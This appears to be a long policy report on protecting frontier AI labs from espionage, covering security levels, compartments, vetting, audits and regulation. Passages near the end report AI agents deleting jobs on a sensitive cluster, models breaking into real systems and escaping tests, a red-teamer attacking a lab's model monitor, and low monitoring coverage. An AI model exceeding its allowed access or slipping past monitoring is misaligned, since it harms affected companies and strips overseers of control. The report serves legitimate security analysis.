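| Remote work | Allowed | On company devices only | From approved fixed locations | Banned |

ISL2 depends mostly on managers. If someone on another team asks how a method works, the manager summarizes what that person needs to know instead of sending the whole document. This costs little, but a careless manager can expose the method with one message to a busy chat channel.

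At ISL3, the lab gives each compartment a written list of members, its own nondisclosure agreement and a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. Software limits access to the listed members and records whatever passes between compartments.

The lab also needs an insider-threat program, meaning people and software that look for signs of misused access. Staff screen new hires, make random checks of desks and devices, and follow a strict routine when someone leaves. The software learns each account's normal behavior, such as its usual hours and files, and raises an alarm when that changes. A researcher who moves to a new project can also set off an alarm by opening unfamiliar files, so staff need time to investigate each alarm. Google had records of Ding's uploads for months before anyone examined them.

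ISL4 is designed on the assumption that a foreign intelligence service has broken into part of the network or placed an employee inside the lab. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every server in one compartment still can't read the files in another. The operating system marks any file derived from a secret one and stops people from copying it elsewhere. The mark doesn't carry over when someone reads the file and writes the idea down on paper, which is why many of the measures at this level apply to people.

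Staff need approval for foreign travel and must report relationships that someone could use to pressure them. They take mandatory vacations so that whoever covers their work might notice something odd. The lab can also set a canary trap by giving each reader a slightly different version of a document, so that it can identify the source if one version leaks.

ISL5 moves the most sensitive work to isolated buildings that meet the standard for a SCIF, a facility where US agencies handle their most closely held intelligence. Staff work in a single compartment and must wait through a cooling-off period before joining another. They may have to live on site. Engineers can't make exceptions to the rules, even to fix a failed system.

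An AI assistant that can read a lab's whole codebase may answer questions from people who aren't allowed to see most of it. A lab can reduce this risk by giving the assistant only the same access as the person using it.

### A training method that 30 researchers know

Suppose a lab has found a way to train models with half the usual computing power, and 30 researchers know about it. Six of them designed it, ten write and run the code, eight prepare the data and six test the finished models. The lab could divide the knowledge like this:

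| Group | What they know at ISL2 | What they know at ISL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Six designers | The whole method | The whole method, which nobody can open alone |
| Ten engineers | The whole method | The parts of the code they maintain |
| Eight data researchers | The whole method | What kind of data it needs |
| Six testers | The whole method | How well the models perform |

At ISL2, 30 people know the whole method, and the lab has mainly kept it from everyone else. If each of them has an independent 1 percent chance a year of passing it on, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. If only six people know the whole method, the chance falls to about 6 percent. The other 24 can still leak the parts they know, and a patient spy could piece several together.

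RAND doesn't require a lab to split a single method this finely. The lab could put all 30 people in one compartment, which would protect its other secrets but do much less to protect this method.

Most of the delay at ISL4 would come from problems that cross the boundaries. When a training run fails, an engineer may not be able to tell a bug from a normal effect of the method, and has to ask a designer. A data researcher who wants to know why the method does badly on medical text needs two people to approve the question, and then gets a summary with the sensitive details removed. At ISL2 either of them could read the documentation or ask a colleague directly.

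Limiting each engineer to a few parts of the code would also hinder new ideas, because engineers would be unlikely to notice that another team's trick could improve the whole. Routine testing would slow down much less, because testers mainly need the model's answers.

### What the Manhattan Project's spies could still pass on

The United States strictly compartmentalized information on a large scale in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". Most of the tens of thousands of workers at its plants in Tennessee and Washington State didn't know what they were making until the bombing of Hiroshima.

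Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was different. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that the scientists had to talk to each other to solve the problem, and they met regularly to discuss the whole project. They lived behind a fence and censors read their mail, but many of them knew a great deal about the project.

Two of those scientists gave the Soviet Union the central idea, implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British delegation, worked on implosion and gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb in 1945. He could also report on uranium enrichment, which he had worked on earlier in New York. Theodore Hall, an American who joined the laboratory at 18, separately told Soviet intelligence about implosion, so Moscow could check the two accounts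 against each other.

Compartments did limit what other spies could offer. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, had seen only the parts he worked on, and the sketches he handed over were crude. It was harder to limit what Fuchs and Hall knew, because their work required them to understand the bomb. In the training-method example, they would be among the six designers.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet program a year or two. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, and a state that stole an AI training method would similarly still need chips.

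Vetting didn't stop Klaus Fuchs or Theodore Hall from passing atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs had been a communist in Germany, but Britain cleared him and American officials relied on that clearance. Codebreakers identified both men years later from intercepted Soviet messages. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison, but US prosecutors never charged Hall.

Secrecy also slowed some of the work. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young technicians at Los Alamos, who ran calculations without knowing what they were for, solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, which is nine times as fast. But the group also changed its procedures, and Feynman, who enjoyed telling stories, may have exaggerated.

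### What a security clearance checks

ISL5 calls for staff with government clearances or an equivalent. A lab can't simply buy clearances, because a company normally requests one for an employee who needs classified information for government work, and the lab's own methods usually aren't classified. To vet people for access to those methods, a lab would need a new arrangement with the government or a private vetting process modeled on clearances.

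For a Top Secret clearance, investigators check the applicant's questionnaire and interview both the applicant and people who know them. Officials then weigh the findings in 13 areas, including foreign influence and past handling of protected information. Having a foreign relative or an old debt doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant, but hiding either from investigators may.

In late 2024, the fastest 90% of Top Secret clearances took about eight months on average, and the fastest 90% of Secret clearances took between four and five. Some people can start work earlier on an interim clearance. Eight months is a long time in AI because better methods have halved the computing power a model needs in roughly that time.

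Vetting is reasonably good at finding debts, criminal records and lies on the form, but much worse at catching capable spies with clean pasts. Ana Montes, whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite as a recruit driven by ideology, spied for Cuba for about 16 years while working at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. She passed a polygraph (lie detector) test during that time. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed two while spying for Moscow.

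Polygraphs show why screening for spies is so hard. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than it believed polygraphs to be. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Reducing that number to about 40 would mean catching only two spies. Any check for something this rare, including software that looks for unusual behavior, has the same problem.

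Automation could make vetting quicker, but not necessarily better. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that the Pentagon is turning to AI to screen the academics it funds. Experts warned that AI may misread ordinary research partnerships and miss real espionage unless humans make the final judgment.

### Labs with many foreign-born researchers

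American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that among the top fifth of AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way. It also reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers.

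Normally, only US citizens can get security clearances. Other people can occasionally get limited access, up to the Secret level. A permanent resident usually waits five years before applying for citizenship, and many researchers wait years for permanent residence first. If 12 of the 30 people who know the training method aren't citizens, a lab that moved the method to ISL5 under the usual clearance rules would have to take them off the work. They would still remember the method, and some might take jobs at a competitor.

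The argument over foreign staff intensified on October 13, 2026, when the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He had studied at MIT, worked at Meta, held a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026).

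Prosecutors also say he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. He has not been convicted. If the account is right, requiring staff to report such contacts might have helped more than checking his work history.

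Advocacy groups quoted in Casiano's *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (2026) see foreign staff at AI companies as a threat because the government oversees them so little. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), Khawam and Schnabel argue that labs can keep recruiting the world's best researchers if they vet people according to risk.

A nationality rule would be simpler to apply, but it would miss people like Montes, Ames and Hall, who were all Americans. It would also conflict with US law, which bars employers from discriminating by race or national origin and, with some exceptions, from turning away citizens, refugees or recent permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Employers may apply stricter rules where a law, regulation or government contract requires them, but a lab's worry about spies isn't enough. In 2023 General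 Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

Other laws limit how a lab can treat any employee or applicant. Security specialists who spoke to the Chinese business site Huxiu recommended lie detector tests and checks on employees' social lives and finances, but a 1988 federal law bans most private employers from using lie detectors on job applicants. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, so a lab there can forbid a former researcher to reveal its secrets but usually can't stop them from joining a rival.

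### The China Initiative

The US government has already tried a campaign centered on one country. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to fight economic espionage, and some of its cases involved real spies. In 2021, for example, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation.

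But many of the cases had little to do with spying. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of them in December 2021 and found that only about a quarter included charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Many accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or jobs on grant forms. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then, though some cases were still open.

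Several of the cases against academics collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, a year after his arrest. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative a month later. Its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no sign of racial bias in the decisions to prosecute, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias.

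The campaign affected many people who had not been accused of anything. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, taken around the time the campaign ended. Of those surveyed, 72 percent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People who feel threatened are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower.

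Driving researchers away can also hand their knowledge to a rival. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, then lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The United States held him for five years before letting him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the missile program.

A lab can avoid much of this by basing its checks on the secrets a person handles instead of where the person comes from. Everyone who works on a sensitive method would face the same checks, report the same kinds of foreign contacts and have a way to challenge a decision. These rules would still be harder on people with family abroad. An engineer with parents in Shanghai has more to report than one with parents in Ohio, and the Chinese government may be able to pressure the parents in Shanghai. A fair program would treat that risk as a reason to offer help, because an employee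 who expects to lose their job is less likely to report a threat.

### The argument over soundproof rooms

The experts in RAND's study agreed that compartmentalizing information and running checks on staff were essential. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms, radio shielding and devices that make windows vibrate with noise. Some experts from commercial cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against a foreign state.

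The intelligence veterans have good examples of unusual ways to eavesdrop. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans took seven years to find the device. In 2014 researchers at MIT recovered speech from silent video of a bag of chips vibrating with the sound. But neither example shows how often spies use such methods against technology companies, and the doubters could fairly answer that most known thieves used easier ones.

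The recorder at OpenAI supports part of each position. It shows that AI labs, and not only embassies, can be bugged. But the device was hidden in toilet paper behind a television, and prosecutors say it was put there by an employee, whom shielded walls wouldn't have kept out. Regular searches of meeting rooms and limits on personal electronics would do more against an attack like that, and they cost much less than rebuilding an office. Shielding makes more sense for the few rooms where people discuss secrets that would attract a top-priority operation.

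The experts were also divided over measures that damage productivity and company culture. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was disruptive, but they disagreed over whether a given lab's secrets were worth the disruption.

### What labs have changed since 2025

OpenAI calls its version of compartments "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 reasoning model in 2024, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. One person familiar with the policy complained, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the policy. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

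By mid-2025 the company had also introduced biometric entry controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the company had tightened its vetting of staff. These accounts all draw on a Financial Times article based on unnamed sources, so they don't confirm each other.

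*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes another report by the same newspaper, from November 2026. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that it expected more to try.

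Job advertisements also reflect the change. Huxiu cites figures from the data company Revelio Labs that show Anthropic's insider-threat openings rising from 14 in 2025 to 33 in 2026, and OpenAI's from nine to 22. OpenAI wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government clearance, for a base salary of up to $500,000. In early 2024 it had asked for three years' experience. Openings show only that a company intends to hire, though, and a former Secret Service agent said both labs were struggling to fill them.

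OpenAI seems to have tightened its rules for people faster than its rules for code. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that it kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their work. AsiaOne, which carried the story, notes that the amount of code may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains no model weights.

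According to one of those people, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. That is a large commitment for a company racing its competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

Tenting and background checks resemble parts of ISL3, but a shared repository that reveals unrelated projects falls short even of ISL2, under which a lab should limit sensitive research to the teams that need it. The size of the gap depends on how much sensitive work OpenAI actually keeps outside that repository, which outsiders can't see.

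### Whistleblowers

Most measures that identify a spy also identify an employee who warns the public. A canary trap exposes the source of a leaked document whether it went to a foreign embassy or a journalist. RAND's list for ISL4 includes monitoring the content of staff communications and reviewing what employees publish. Employees who know about this may keep their concerns to themselves.

OpenAI has already given its staff reasons to be careful about what they say. Until May 2024, its exit agreements allowed it to threaten former employees with the loss of shares they had earned if they criticized the company. It dropped the terms after reporters revealed them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company more recently fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling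 confidential information. Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers endangered real secrets or embarrassed their employer, because the evidence is confidential.

Employees still talk to outsiders. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) relied on more than two dozen sources who feared that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Under ISL4, fewer of them would have known enough to be worried, and fewer might have risked speaking.

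US law protects employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover talking to the press, and it may not help an employee who thinks a model is dangerous but can't point to a law the lab has broken.

RAND includes safe reporting channels as early as ISL2, so it treats whistleblowing as compatible with secrecy. But an internal channel is of little use when the complaint is about the people who run the lab. US intelligence agencies have inspectors general with the clearances to investigate such complaints and a duty to report serious problems to Congress. A lab with strict compartments would similarly need a few independent reviewers with access to every compartment. Those reviewers would know as much as the designers do, so a foreign intelligence service would have strong reason to try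 to recruit them.

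## Checking how secure a lab is, and who can require more

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is too low to reliably keep out a state's hackers. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a story published by The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, said it could not verify the report and got no immediate reply from either company.

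Anthropic objected to the ratings, saying that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Published accounts include no response from OpenAI to the substance of the ratings.

The objection is serious because outsiders can't see much of what separates SL2 from SL3. They can't count the copies of the weights, measure how much data leaves a server or see how often engineers use an emergency override. A rating based on interviews and public documents could be too low if a lab has recently fixed a problem, or too high if it has problems that nobody mentioned. Earlier outside judgments had the same limitation. In 2024, the consulting firm Gladstone AI talked to insiders at several leading labs and concluded that some had pitiful protection against espionage (The Washington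 Times, 2024).

For Anthropic, though, the rating is believable even without the unnamed sources. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and Anthropic says its protections don't cover sophisticated ones. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at both companies, told the Financial Times on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". The public evidence about OpenAI is thinner.

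"At or just below SL3" is also less exact than it sounds. RAND wrote its framework to give developers and policymakers a shared language, and no official body certifies labs against it. Two careful reviewers could weigh the same lab's gaps differently and disagree by most of a level.

### What Anthropic discloses about its own security

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is probably the most detailed public statement by any lab. Its 186 pages include an appendix on the security of model weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, explains that Anthropic designs its protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, and so are states that attack with several new zero-days in a row. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, is secure enough to stop them.

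Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from outside providers, whose security varies. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can respond. As Anthropic checks customers more strictly and makes distillation less useful, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

The appendix lists ten controls. Some appeared in Anthropic's 2025 announcement, such as limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval for access to weights. Others include hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts and a rule that servers run only approved programs. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. Readers learn that the company limits outgoing data, for example, but can't tell whether the limit has exceptions large enough for the weights to be smuggled out.

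These protections also have to cover Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally and describes as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and criticizes the company for leaving states out of scope. SL4 is a sensible starting point for a strong unreleased model.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

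Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set a higher security goal for the models the company now has, which was to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive even for states.

In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic made the security standard for the model easier to meet. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who already have access to systems that process the weights, or can request it. Critics objected that this could describe hundreds of people, some of them outside the company. The change may still have been more honest than keeping a promise that Anthropic couldn't fulfill, since defending against a company's own engineers is one of the hardest parts of SL3.

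Anthropic's 2026 policy covers insiders again, but only in a recommendation for the whole industry. According to thezvi's summary of version 3.4, the recommendation is that theft of the weights should not significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic's own current protections do not cover such insiders.

A lab that reports on itself can also make honest mistakes. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, the company raised the February rating to low because it had overlooked the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but for six months anyone relying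 on the first report had the wrong rating, and no outsider was in a position to notice.

### What the labs promise

Other leading labs publish similar policies. OpenAI has the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Meta has the *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), and xAI, now part of SpaceX, has the *Risk Management Framework* (2025). Labs revise these documents often, so the table gives the version of each.

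| Company | Version | What it promises on security | Attackers it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2026 | Its ASL-3 protections for its most capable models | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Stronger controls for models with "High" capability; no further development of "Critical" ones until it has specified adequate controls | No grade of attacker |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 2026 | SL2 plus extra measures, for misuse risks | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers |
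| Meta | February 2025 | For high-risk models, access only for a core team and protection against hacking; for critical ones, as much protection as is feasible and commercially practicable | No grade of attacker |
| xAI | August 2025 | Security good enough to prevent theft of critical model information | Motivated non-state attackers |

None of the five commits to stopping a state that has targeted the lab. The policies that name a type of attacker are still more useful than those that don't, because a test could show that a company had broken a promise to stop "motivated non-state attackers". It would be hard to show that Meta had failed to do what was commercially practicable, since Meta decides what that is.

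### Reviewing documents

The cheapest way to check a lab is to read its documents, such as policies, network diagrams, access lists and incident reports. A reviewer can find missing rules and contradictory claims. But a document review can't show whether anyone follows the rules, and the defense contractors that scored themselves near the maximum also had paperwork.

The AI evaluation group METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on harmful behavior by AI models, so its review did not cover theft of the weights. METR describes the review as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. According to thezvi, the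 board-like trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an outside review of the whole report but had not done so.

Many technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also get a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how they protect customer data. In the most thorough version, the auditors test whether the company's controls worked over several months. But the company largely decides which controls they test, and a good result is little evidence that it could keep out an intelligence service.

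### Inspecting the site

An inspector who visits can check whether the documents are accurate. She can pick a server at random and ask who has logged in to it, follow a cable to see where it goes, or try her visitor's badge on doors it shouldn't open. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called on December 4 for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. Anthropic has announced deeper access for outside evaluators, and METR expects different terms for its future work with the company.

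Random checks are good at finding common faults but usually miss rare ones. If 5 percent of a lab's 2,000 servers have a serious fault, an inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the problem is a forgotten copy of the weights on a single server, the same inspection has only a 3 percent chance of finding it. The inspector would have to search every machine to be sure of finding that copy, and would need some way to know that the lab had disclosed them all.

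An inspection also shows only how secure a lab is on the day it takes place. A lab that knows the date can tidy up beforehand, and an engineer can create a new exception to the security rules the following week.

### Hiring attackers

A hired attack team, usually called a red team, tries to steal something and reports how far it got. A successful theft is the most convincing evidence that a lab is *insecure*, because it is hard to explain away. Companies also pay members of the public to find flaws. In September 2026, a participant in a bug-hunting program used Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Early that year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own models' activity and found several new weaknesses.

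A failed attack is much weaker evidence. If ten independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). To show that it is below 5 percent, the lab would need 59 failures in a row. These figures apply only to attackers as good as the testers. Ten professionals working for a few months are roughly an OC3 operation, so their failure supports a claim to SL3 and not much more.

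Testers can partly make up for this by starting partway through an attack. The lab gives them an employee's account, or tells them to assume they have a zero-day in the login system, and then sees whether the remaining defenses hold. The testers then don't need to find rare flaws that a state may already know about. They still can't do everything a state does, because no lab will let a contractor bribe its engineers or threaten their parents.

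Banks already test their security with simulated attacks. In tests that follow the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework, one firm studies who is likely to attack the bank and how, and a second firm imitates those attackers on the bank's live systems. Only a handful of the bank's staff know about the test. Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo such a test at least every three years. An AI lab could use almost the same procedure, with the testers trying to copy a harmless file from the server that holds the model weights.

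### Monitoring all the time

Automatic checks can continue between visits. Sensors can record how much data leaves each server, which programs run there and who opens the weights. They can send the results to an independent reviewer as well as to the lab. RAND's limits on outgoing data suit this method because they are numerical, so an outside auditor could confirm every hour that a server had stayed under its limit.

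Anthropic uses AI to monitor its models' activity inside the company, but the monitoring's coverage is its weak point. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company checks all of some kinds of traffic but only 0.2 percent of another. At that rate, an intruder or model that sent 100 suspicious requests would have about an 18 percent chance of having any of them checked, and it would take about 1,150 requests to raise that chance to 90 percent. In another case, an AI agent outside the monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and staff noticed because the jobs were gone.

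A fault can also disable the monitoring that should reveal it. For 11 months, a setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms turned off both the biological weapons filters and the recording of what they would have caught. A few contractors on those platforms also obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. They had this access for several weeks, until an outsider alerted Anthropic, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes (The Next Web). The contractors did not obtain any model weights. Like many defense contractors, Anthropic responded quickly once it knew about the problem but took a long time to discover it.

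Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the break-ins to a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment. Anthropic did not notice them until events at OpenAI prompted a review, in which it scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four such tests (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The AI platform Hugging Face announced an attack on itself days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

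Monitoring tools need broad access, which also makes them targets. The SolarWinds program that carried the Russian backdoor was a network monitoring product. If a regulator wanted a live feed from a lab, the safest design would be a one-way link that sends out only totals.

### Nuclear plants, chemical sites and hospitals

The US government both sets the security rules for nuclear power plants and checks that plants meet them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers that plants must be able to defeat and keeps the details secret. At least once every three years, a trained team stages a mock assault on each plant with laser weapons. The plant knows the date in advance, which makes the test easier, but during the 1990s the mock attackers still found significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. If the guards fail, the plant must add protection before the inspectors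 leave.

The nuclear rules also have a limit that matters for AI. They don't require plant owners to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. Congress and the regulators left that job to the military. A law that required an AI lab to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state would therefore ask more of a software company than the US asks of a nuclear plant. (Spies don't usually announce themselves with an army, though, so the government can't take over the job in the same way.)

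Chemical plants had a more flexible system. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security sorted risky sites into four tiers and set 18 security goals, such as controlling who enters. Each site wrote its own plan for meeting the goals, and inspectors approved the plan and then visited. This suits industries where every site is different, as is the case with AI data centers. But Congress let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023, leaving more than 3,000 sites without these inspections.

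Hospitals and health insurers mostly police themselves. They must protect patients' records, report large breaches publicly and pay fines if regulators find they were careless, but regulators rarely check their security before something goes wrong. In 2024, the health department's inspector general found that the department's audits had covered only eight of 180 requirements, and none of the eight concerned physical or technical safeguards. The same year, hackers got into Change Healthcare, a payments company, through a remote login that lacked multi-factor authentication, and took data on well over 100 million people.

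Fines after a breach would work worse for AI labs than for hospitals. A hospital that loses patient records usually finds out eventually, because criminals demand a ransom or sell the data. A spy agency that copies an AI model does neither, so the lab may never find out. Testing security before a breach, as is done at nuclear sites, therefore looks like the better model. It is also practical, because there are only a few dozen nuclear sites and even fewer frontier labs.

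### What the current rules require

President Trump and the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check. How much the accord helps against espionage depends on whether those standards cover model weights and whether the auditors can test systems as well as read documents.

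| Rule | What it requires | Timing | Use against theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | December 31, 2026; standards due January 31, 2027 | Depends on the standards |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | Labs must describe how they secure unreleased weights |
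| New York's RAISE Act | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | Faster reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Law from 2027, audits from 2028 | An outside check every year |
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models and the hardware they run on | Commission can enforce it since August 2, 2026 | A direct duty, with large fines |

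California's law requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft by outsiders and insiders. It doesn't set a required level of security, so a lab that openly aims to stop only criminals can comply. The reporting rule has a larger gap, because the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign agency copied a model and secretly ran it in its own data center, the lab might have no duty under this provision to tell California.

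New York's law will apply to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A large lab would pay its staff more than that in two weeks. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. But if auditors only check whether a lab follows its own framework, they will pass a lab that follows a weak one.

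The EU has stronger formal powers. The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Companies that sign a voluntary code accompanying the law agree to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI has signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta has refused.

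The Commission mainly has access to the models and the paperwork. It would need American cooperation to inspect a data center in Texas. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, over the agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other companies. Those cases may show how much access the companies will give the Commission.

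Agencies without such powers depend on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to share. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly going to withhold new models from it, Anthropic's second such refusal in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The US government came close to using a stronger tool, export controls. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required companies to get a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, and to meet security conditions for storing them abroad. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule.

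### Help that only a government can give

Rosen argues that the government should do more than write rules, and that labs need its classified threat assessments and its specialists, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. An intelligence agency that has broken into a foreign hacking group may know which labs the group is studying, which supplier it plans to go through and which employee it hopes to recruit. A lab has no legal way to collect that information. The NSA learned how much F-35 data foreign spies had taken by spying on them.

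This kind of help has some precedent. After Operation Aurora in 2010, Google reportedly asked the NSA to help it work out how the attackers had got in. The NSA also offers free services to defense contractors, including one that blocks connections to known malicious sites. It could extend these services to AI labs fairly quickly.

Classified warnings are awkward to use. The lab needs cleared staff to receive them and an approved room to read them in. Those staff may then have to tell an engineer to remove software without explaining why. A warning can also be too narrow. The one QinetiQ received in 2007 covered only two laptops, and the company did not investigate further.

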